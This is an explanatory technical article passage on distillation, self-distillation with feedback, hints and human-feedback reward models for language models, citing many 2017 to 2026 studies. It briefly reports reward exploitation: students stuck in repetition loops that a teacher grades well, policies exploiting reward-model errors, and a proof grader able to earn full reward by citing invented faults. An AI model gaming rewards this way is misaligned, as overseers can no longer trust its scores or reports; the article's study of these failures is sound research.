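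The 7B model's grades did contain some information about correctness. When the model graded one correct and one wrong attempt by the original student, it gave the correct one the higher average grade about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the pushes on different tokens largely cancelled out when the update combined them, but they have not tested this.

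A teacher can also be less effective if it writes too differently from the student. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, the one whose most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's produced the better student. Li and colleagues improved the result with the other teacher by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of that teacher's solutions. Sang and colleagues also found that copying first helped in their experiment.

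The student seems to learn a way of working more than the answers to particular problems. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose 7,000 training problems that two teachers had both solved and 7,000 that both had failed, based on one attempt each. The teacher trained with reinforcement learning raised the student's average on six mathematics tests from 25.5% to 29.9% with the solved problems and to 31.6% with the failed ones. The other teacher did not improve the student's average with either set.

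Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the places where a teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, which keeps different lines of reasoning open. They altered a teacher to spread its probability in the same places as a successful one while keeping its own ranking of tokens. The altered teacher improved the student, which suggests that learning where to consider alternatives is useful in itself.

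### Long attempts and repetition

Token grades become less reliable as an attempt gets longer, because the student's text becomes less like what the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues tested this by having the teacher finish partly written attempts. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the lead was only 2 points. If the teacher can hardly do better than the student at finishing an attempt, its grade for the next token is unlikely to be useful.

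The same team trained a student with six different limits on the length of its attempts. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. Under the longest limit, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of attempts and then earlier and earlier. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

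Repetition causes a related failure. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a student stuck repeating the same text. Once the loop has begun, the teacher also assigns a high probability to its continuing, so the repeated tokens get good grades. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour, but that behaviour can still be bad, as it is here.

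Some grades are wrong because the student and teacher divide text into tokens differently. If the student writes a formatting marker as three tokens and the teacher would have split it elsewhere, the teacher gives the student's first token a low probability even though the marker is correct. When Fu and colleagues ignored the grades on such markers, the student's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. Comparing the models on several tokens that the teacher favoured at each position, instead of only the one the student wrote, raised it to 41.7%. The teacher scored 56.0%. But in a test with different models, Li and colleagues found that grading one token per position worked about as well as comparing several.

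The teacher and student can also use different markers to end a response. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) links this mismatch to students that write longer and longer attempts. The remedy is to match the probabilities of the two markers, since making the student stop at either one is not enough.

### How often the grades point toward a right answer

Even when training works, most of the teacher's influence may have little to do with correctness. Armandpour and colleagues at Apple generated between 45,000 and 200,000 continuations per question to estimate which next tokens gave a student the best chance of a right answer. They then scored how closely the update from a teacher's grades matched the ideal update, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite directions).

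Across two small student models and two sets of questions, the average score was between 0.03 and 0.06 on wrong attempts and between 0.001 and 0.012 on correct ones. This suggests that a teacher is more useful on failures than on successes, although the researchers only compared directions and did not train models to check. Many disagreements between teacher and student concern style, such as writing "four" instead of "4". A weak average can still add up over millions of tokens if the irrelevant updates cancel out.

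Token grades can also reduce the number of problems a student can solve at all. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, measured eight pairs of students and teachers before and after distillation. Accuracy with one attempt rose in all eight. With 1,024 attempts, it fell by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points in three of the four mathematics pairs. In the two programming pairs and the two factual-question pairs, it rose by 7 to 18 points at the largest number of attempts.

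The mathematics results resemble the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after pass-fail training. They also qualify the view, based on a student that copied R1's solutions, that a teacher always extends what a student can do. Ge and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible even if the teacher is more accurate on every problem, because an update that improves the student's performance on one problem can slightly worsen it on another.

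### The limit set by the teacher

When the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher, all its grades are zero, even on failed attempts. Ordinary on-policy distillation therefore stops improving the student once it matches the teacher, and most students stop improving before then. In the experiment by Sang and colleagues, the best 1.7B student scored 79.3% on MATH, while an 8B model trained with GRPO scored 88.4%.

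In the same paper, Sang and colleagues also tested a teacher the same size as the student. They trained a 1.7B model with GRPO and distilled it into a fresh 1.7B model, which reached 76.5%. Training the student directly had given 75.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the 8B teacher's benefit therefore came from what the larger model had learned, and grading every token added little by itself.

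This method alone doesn't explain how the strongest model improves, since that model has no better teacher to copy. A developer can train copies of it in different subjects and distil them into one model, but each copy still has to learn its skill in some other way.

Two variants have produced students that outperform their teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and trains the student to exaggerate the difference by a chosen factor. If reinforcement learning doubled a token's probability, a factor of 1.25 would multiply it by about 2.4 instead, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to one. Students trained with this factor outperformed teachers that specialised in one subject, but a factor of 1.5 could make training unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with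 On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed an 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's performance collapsed partway through training and never reached the teacher's level.

These results show that a student can score higher than its teacher. But the puzzle teacher had already learned the task through GRPO, and extrapolation can only extend an earlier improvement. A developer without a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher by giving the copy extra information, such as a correct solution or a comment on the student's mistakes.

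## Experiments with written feedback and hints

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's program crashed because it divided by zero. A pass-fail reward gives this attempt 0, the same as an empty file. But the environment that ran the program also reported the type of error, the line where it happened (line 73) and the last input. A model that reads this report may be able to work out what to change.

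Putting the report in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, though, so the model may make the same mistake when given the problem again without the report. To train the model, a developer has to turn the report into parameter changes that still help when the report is absent.

### One model as student and teacher

Hübotter and colleagues do this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model grades its own attempt after seeing the feedback. One round goes as follows.

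1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The environment runs the attempt and returns its report.
3. The same model reads the problem and the report, then computes the probability it would now give each token of the original attempt. It writes nothing new.
4. The training program calculates each token's advantage with the formula for on-policy distillation, using the probabilities with the report as the teacher's and those without it as the student's.
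5. The update changes how the model responds to the problem alone.

In a small demonstration, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returned all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a range ending at "n + 1", and the feedback was "Don't include n". When the model reread its answer with this feedback, it gave lower probabilities to the tokens that set the end of the range and almost the same probabilities to most other tokens. If the probability of "+ 1" fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, its advantage would be −2.20.

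When the environment returns only a pass or a fail, SDPO uses a successful attempt from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. Processing this feedback adds little computing time. The teacher's parameters have to change slowly, because training eventually broke down when the teacher used the student's latest parameters at every step.

SDPO's main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

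The error reports account for only part of the gain in programming. By step 60, the model had reached 39.9% when trained with the reports alone, 42.6% with its own successful programs alone, and 48.3% with both. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token grades in each attempt into a single number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so the feedback helped even without separate credit for each token.

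### New problems

The programming result has a serious weakness because SDPO trained and tested the model on the same problems, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them. A model could therefore score well by memorizing programs that worked in training.

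Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into two equal sets, trained on one for 200 steps and tested on both. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

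Between 76% and 91% of SDPO's gain on the training problems carried over to test cases not used in training, so the model had done more than fit the tests it was trained on. But what it learned about those problems didn't help with others. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions per training problem than GRPO did. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. The original comparison had stopped at around 80, when SDPO was still ahead.

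The same thing happened in science. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% in chemistry with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. Its average in the other four subjects fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues had found little forgetting on three general tests, where SDPO's average was slightly above GRPO's. The damage may therefore depend on how similar the other tasks are to the training task.

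A set of about 65 training problems is easy to memorise, and SDPO might work better with a larger one. However, training with GRPO on the same set still improved results on new problems.

### Training the teacher and changing the update

SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to interpret feedback. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) also train that ability. Their method, VPD, alternates between updating a teacher and a student that share the same parameters. The teacher sees passed and failed attempts with their feedback and learns to give the passed ones higher probabilities, so VPD needs a verifier's result for each attempt as well as the feedback. The student learns from the improved teacher, much as in SDPO, and gets five updates for each one the teacher gets.

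On the LiveCodeBench problems, VPD scored 49.6%, SDPO 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%. Li and colleagues followed SDPO's test set-up, so the overlap between training and test problems affects these figures too. Their GRPO run also scored higher than Hübotter and colleagues' run, which cuts SDPO's lead over GRPO from 7.6 points to 1.7. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2% with VPD, 74.4% with SDPO and 73.1% with GRPO. The VPD average rose to 78.1% when the model wrote its own criticism of its failed attempts.

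Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, change the update instead. They assume that the model does at least as well on average with the feedback as without it, and they prove that SDPO's kind of update can still make the student worse. Suppose a problem has three possible responses, with these invented probabilities:

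| Response | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Share of the moved probability, reverse KL | Share of the moved probability, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | (loses probability) | (loses probability) |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 49% | 68% | 32% |

The teacher's average reward is 0.505 and the student's is 0.40. Both updates take probability away from the mediocre response, which the teacher almost never gives. An idealised small step on the reverse KL divergence, which SDPO's basic form uses, moves about two-thirds of that probability to the bad response, and the student's average reward falls. Agrawal and colleagues use cross-entropy, which weights each response by the teacher's probability. This moves the student straight toward the teacher, so two-thirds goes to the excellent response and the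 reward rises.

Their method, DistIL, also attributes disagreements that appear later in the attempt partly to early tokens. It is a version of DAgger, an older method in which a learner acts and an expert indicates what it should have done in each situation. With SDPO's programming set-up, DistIL scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% after five hours of training with DistIL, compared with 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. The same doubt about new problems applies to the programming scores.

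### Hints before and during an attempt

A model can also get help before it finishes an attempt. The benefit for pass-fail training follows from the informative-group formula. Suppose a model solves a task 0.1% of the time, and a hint raises this to 20%. With groups of eight, the chance of at least one pass and one fail goes from 0.8% to

1 − 0.2⁸ − 0.8⁸ = 83%

The model needs about ten attempts per informative group instead of about 1,000. The average information in one result rises from 0.01 to 0.72 bits.

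Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, published two studies of this approach in 2025, one in mathematics and one in software engineering. In both, a fixed teacher model gave hints to a student model that was learning from a verifier. Siegel and Hendryx, writing about the work for the company, argue that hints matter most on long tasks. A software agent can make thousands of changes without passing the tests, and its chance of solving the task without help falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

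In the software study, *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the agent first tries to fix a program by itself, and unit tests check the result. The agent receives guidance only if the fix fails. This guidance can be a plan, feedback from the environment or help in exploring it. Successful attempts then serve as examples for fine-tuning, and a further stage trains the model to prefer passing attempts to failing ones. The unit tests still determine the reward, so a bad hint wastes computing time but doesn't earn a reward for a wrong program.

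The most direct hint is part of a solution. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, mention methods that show the model the beginning of an expert's solution and let it finish. In the 20-step combination lock, a model that guesses succeeds once in 32 attempts if the first 15 steps are already done, instead of once in a million, and 22% of groups of eight attempts are informative. Once the model has learned the last five steps, the developer can start it after ten steps, and later after five.

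This gradual withdrawal matters because the update trains only the steps the student takes itself. A student that always starts from step 15 may become very good at finishing from there but remain unable to reach that step on its own. The procedure also requires a known solution that the student can continue. It works best when difficulty builds up over many steps, and helps less when the solution depends on one idea near the beginning.

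### Removing the hint

A model that learns to succeed with a hint may still fail without it. To test this, Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a problem, receive written criticism from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and try again. They then measured Llama's accuracy on the first attempt, before any criticism.

Rewarding both attempts with GRPO worked inconsistently, because the model could use the criticism to succeed on its second attempt without improving its first. Song and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. The first trains the model to write the revised response from the original problem alone. The second adds the task of predicting the criticism.

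| Test, first attempt without feedback | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from revisions | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
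| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

On the puzzles, the skill clearly survived without the feedback. In mathematics the advantage was only a few points. (The mathematics figures come from models trained on the problem set that accompanied DAPO.)

Learning from revisions required two changes to the usual update. First, GRPO subtracts the revised attempts' average reward from each one's reward, so if all eight pass, each gets an advantage of zero, even when only two of the eight first attempts passed. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so each revision gets +0.75 and the model still learns from it.

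The second change concerns the weight given to each revision. An exact correction would multiply that weight by the ratio of the revision's probability without the criticism to its probability with it. For a hint that raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 20%, the average weight of a success would be 1/200, which would cancel the gain in frequency. These weights also vary widely when responses are long. Song and colleagues left the correction out, accepting some bias in exchange for more stable training and higher scores.

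The content of the criticism mattered. Learning from revisions did much worse when the criticism was replaced with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. But the critic was almost thirty times the size of the student and could probably solve many of the problems itself, so the gains may come partly from the larger model's knowledge, as in ordinary distillation. Criticism from people would also add outside knowledge, but it would cost much more per attempt.

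### Information the student will never have

Some feedback helps the teacher in ways the student can't copy on new questions. Suppose a question has four options and the student gives each a probability of 0.25. A teacher that has been given the answer key gives the right letter a probability near 1, so that letter gets an advantage of about +1.39. The student can use this to memorise the answer to that question but not to answer a new one, because nothing in the new question indicates which letter is in the key.

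*DemoPSD* (2026) expresses this gap as the mutual information between the teacher's next token and its private information, given everything the student can see. In the example, the gap is 2 bits, and training on other questions cannot remove it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) links the mismatch to instability in long training runs and to students reproducing traces of the hidden information. A worked solution causes fewer problems when its steps follow from the question, because the student could in principle find them too.

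Even then, a teacher that can see the solution has no need to show doubt or try alternatives. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes an experiment in which giving the teacher such information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. The students learned to skip a stage of reasoning that they needed without the solution. The review attributes the drop to the type of information, not to self-distillation itself. Some researchers therefore limit what the teacher sees. *MASS* (2026), for example, masks influential parts of the solution and combines several masked versions.

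Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested each step from giving a teacher model a worked solution to getting a better student. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 0% to 59% on hard problems that the 8B model had failed 12 times, and from 63% to 88.5% when the teacher had to continue a student's attempt that already contained an error.

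The same experiment shows that the correctness of the feedback matters. When the teacher received a solution to a different problem, the 8B model's rate of recovery from errors fell from 63% to 53.5%, and the 4B model's fell from 66% to 51%.

But the teachers often failed to find the student's mistake even when they could solve the problem. With the correct solution available, they identified only 13% to 25.5% of partial attempts that contained an error. The teachers had to give an explicit verdict in this test, and their token probabilities might contain information that a verdict doesn't. Qiu and Agarwal therefore also trained students with teachers that saw only the problem.

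That comparison undermines the usual explanation of the gains. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a long block of reasoning before answering. The largest gains came when the teacher used this mode and the student did not. Under those conditions, students whose teacher had not seen the solution scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B than students whose teacher had. The students had mostly learned to imitate the thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues reached the same conclusion about this form of self-distillation, and found that showing the teacher the solution barely changed its probabilities.

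The model must also be able to understand the feedback. In the original experiments, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Li and colleagues found that SDPO's performance fell to almost zero on a pretrained model that had not learned to follow instructions. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO still did better. GRPO also did better in mathematics, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because imprecise feedback reinforces wrong steps.

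### Problems with no successes

Most of these results show faster learning and don't measure what a model can do with a very large number of attempts. On the binary matrix puzzle, for example, the model started with a pass rate of 0.1% and learned to succeed reliably. If the starting rate applied to every puzzle, even the untrained model would solve 63% of them within 1,000 attempts at each.

Hübotter and colleagues came closer to testing the limit by applying SDPO to one difficult problem at a time. They chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, or less than about one in 2,000 per attempt. A pass-fail reward can't help on such a problem until the model first succeeds. SDPO updated the model after every 16 attempts, using the reports from the failed attempts.

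Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation in which the model kept reading its earlier feedback. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. The overlap between training and test problems doesn't undermine this result, because the aim was to solve those specific problems.

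SDPO solved one problem, after 321 attempts, that neither of the other methods solved. The feedback seems to have helped the model reach a solution through many small changes, because reading a single report was rarely enough. On 78% of the difficult problems, the teacher's initial accuracy was zero. However, solving one problem doesn't show that the model gained a new ability. If the untrained model's pass rate on that problem were one in 5,000, there would still be a more than 50% chance that all 2,944 of its independent attempts failed.

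Agrawal and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 738 mathematics problems chosen because it had failed them in 512 attempts. GRPO, which used pass-fail rewards, did not change the model. DistIL, which used worked solutions as feedback, raised its single-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in a few attempts from 69.5% to 77.6%. Fine-tuning directly on the solutions lowered the single-attempt score to 43.1%. Written solutions can thus produce learning where pass-fail rewards produce none, though GRPO would have had a learning signal if the set had included easier problems.

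These gains were on other problems, so they don't show whether the model could now solve the ones it had always failed. Qiu and Agarwal examined this directly and found that repeated self-distillation raised the share of training questions that a student solved within eight attempts, mostly by making occasional successes more frequent. On questions never answered correctly in the initial screening, students that answered without the thinking mode remained unreliable.

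## Experiments with human judgement

People can recognise good work in areas where nobody has managed to write a verifier. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip, but anyone can judge this from a video. The same is true of stories, explanations and proofs in ordinary language. But a model in training makes far more attempts than people can review, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest.

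### From a choice to a reward

In the most common method, a person sees two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the two numbers into the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B has 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Chess ratings are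 similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

The trained reward model then replaces the verifier. Its scores rarely tie, so GRPO gets non-zero advantages from almost every group of attempts, even when every attempt is poor. Whether training on those advantages improves the language model depends on how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

### Backflips and instructions

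Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that training a reward model on human choices could work with little human time. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while a simulated robot learned from its rewards. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices produced nearly the same results as training on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

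On some tasks, people gave more useful feedback than a program did. In the racing game Enduro, a standard algorithm had trouble learning because it rarely passed another car by chance. The human raters tended to favour any progress toward passing, which worked like partial credit, and the model trained on their feedback did better.

People had to keep choosing between clips throughout training. When the reward model for the game Pong learned only from early clips, the AI player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The early clips covered too little of the game for the reward model to detect this failure.

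Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work, which had three stages.

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
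3. PPO trained the language model on the reward model's scores for 31,000 further prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage.

Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A verifier could not have provided most of this training, because about 57% of customers' requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing and only 18% were for classification and question answering.

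### Disagreement and cost

When two InstructGPT contractors compared the same pair of responses, they agreed 72.6% of the time. Contractors in a second group, whose choices were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. If every pair has a better response and every rater picks it with the same probability, agreement of 72.6% implies that a rater picks it 84% of the time. One choice then provides about 0.36 bits of information about which response is better, compared with 1 bit from a perfect rater.

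Rankings collect information faster, but not by as much as the number of comparisons suggests. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but it carries at most about 18.5 bits because there are only 362,880 possible orders. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted when they treated the pairs as separate examples, and they solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

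Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. A reward model trained on one set of contractors predicted their choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The gap is small, but all the contractors came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training fits InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group.

The price of a judgement depends mostly on how long it takes. For the video games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. An expert needs much longer to judge a long proof than to choose between two short clips. Lambert writes that data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million kept many open research groups from using the method to train language models.

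Raters also make careless errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip was, which lowers the 82% in the earlier example to 79%. On most of the Atari games, the model often learned about as much from human choices as from 40% fewer choices made by a program with access to the true score. The researchers suggest that mistakes, inconsistent contractors and uneven working hours may explain the gap. Fatigue may contribute to all of these, but the researchers did not measure it separately.

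### Scores, comments and corrections

When each human judgement is expensive, developers have a reason to ask people for more than a choice. Suppose a model summarises a news report about a strike and gets the year wrong.

| Form of feedback | Example | What it can convey | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The second summary is better | At most 1 bit | Recognise the better summary |
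| Score | 62 out of 100 | At most 6.7 bits | Use the scale consistently |
| Comment | The strike began in 2019, and the summary leaves out how it ended | What is wrong and where | Find and explain the faults |
| Correction | A rewritten summary | A target for every token | Do the task |

A score conveys less information in practice than it could in theory, because people find it hard to use a scale consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for this reason. To test the two kinds of feedback without human error, they also had a program supply either the true total rewards or comparisons based on them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither kind was consistently better on the games.

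A correction carries the most information, but only someone who can do the task can write one. A comment is easier to write and leaves the rewriting to the model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a person comments on a response and the model writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the comment, and the model then learns to produce such revisions from the original request alone. As with SDPO, small models struggle to use the feedback. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 followed the feedback correctly 38.5% of the time, while the version with about 350 million parameters did so 1.0% of the time.

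### Pausing to ask an expert

Comments can also improve the reward model. Once a model starts to exploit a reward model's errors, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of its output falls. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested stopping training at that point and having an expert comment on fresh attempts. The reward model learns from these comments before training resumes.

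In these experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 commented on thousand-word stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 commented on plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In both cases, the reward model was another copy of the model being trained. Ye and Benton first had the expert score every attempt, which raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each method achieved with less expert feedback.

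| Source of the reward | Stories: share of the gain | Research plans: share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with instructions revised after expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the expert judgements | About 35%, with 1/30 |
| Small model fine-tuned on less expert feedback | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
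| Small model fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

Revising the instructions helped with stories but not with research plans. Fine-tuning worked much better. In the fine-tuned versions, the updates came at fixed intervals because the reward models held up well enough that there was no need to wait for a drop in quality.

To see whether the comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest comment-based version. The student began exploiting it within 200 steps of every update. A reward model trained on comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. This suggests that most of the useful information was in the comments. However, the score-only model produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and that may account for some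 of the difference.

The time saved would be large if human experts behaved like Claude. Scoring every story attempt took roughly 150,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, while a twentieth of the judgements would take 1,250. But the same model supplied the feedback and measured the result, so the experiment shows how efficiently a student model can learn one judge's preferences, not whether people would like the stories. There were also only one or two runs of each method.

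### Teaching a model to mark proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek used scores from human experts, but by the end the training no longer needed them. By late 2025, rewards for final answers had taught leading models to solve nearly all the problems in competitions such as AIME. But the paper reports that those models still often wrote invalid proofs, because such rewards don't check the reasoning and a theorem may have no numerical answer to check. The models were also bad at judging proofs, and often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

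The team therefore trained a grader from experts' scores:

1. It collected 17,503 problems that required proofs, mostly from mathematics olympiads and similar contests.
2. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds.
3. Mathematical experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
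4. GRPO trained a language model to write a critique of each proof and predict the expert's score.

The grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, provided that it used the required format. If the expert gave 0.5 and the grader gave 0, for example, the reward was 0.5. (DeepSeek calls the grader a verifier, but it is a language model and can be wrong in ways that an answer key can't.)

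This reward had a loophole. Suppose a proof fails because of a gap in its last step. The grader could score it 0, report a nonexistent error in the first step, and still get the full reward. A model that used that critique to revise its proof would fix the wrong step.

The experts therefore also scored the critiques, and the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the proof's score. The team then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the grader received little or no reward for a critique based on invented faults. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores remained as accurate as before. Because the team had trained the grader to raise the meta-verifier's scores, this increase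 is weaker evidence of improvement than a fresh assessment by the experts would have been.

The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own critique

A model gets 0 for presenting a worthless proof as perfect, but 0.24 for admitting the failure and explaining it well. For a proof worth 0.5, it gets a total of 0.62 if it assesses the proof honestly and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. Only a correct proof that the model also rates as correct can earn 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

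### How automatic labels replaced the experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the experts needed more time for each proof. The team first generated several critiques of each proof for the experts to review. It then noticed that checking a claimed error is easier than finding one, and that the meta-verifier could do the checking.

In the automatic procedure, the grader writes many independent critiques of a proof, and several runs of the meta-verifier vote on each critique that reports a fault. If the votes uphold enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they uphold no reported fault, the proof gets 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to the experts. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but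 give no figure.

Repetition helps when the grader detects an error only occasionally. If one critique has a 10% chance of catching it, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the grader never detects a kind of error, more critiques won't help, and the procedure will label the faulty proof as correct. The next version of the grader would then learn the same mistake.

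Using a large amount of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results are stronger evidence than the company's test on 91 easier problems, in which the company's own grader scored the model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

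The results show that a limited amount of expert scoring can start a training process that later runs without it. They don't show how much of the success came from the scoring, because there was no matching run without it. Human judgement was also not the only way to succeed. If a model writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and the paper notes that Seed-Prover, which works this way, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The case for human judgement is stronger for work that nobody can translate into a formal language.

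### Judging work that people could not produce

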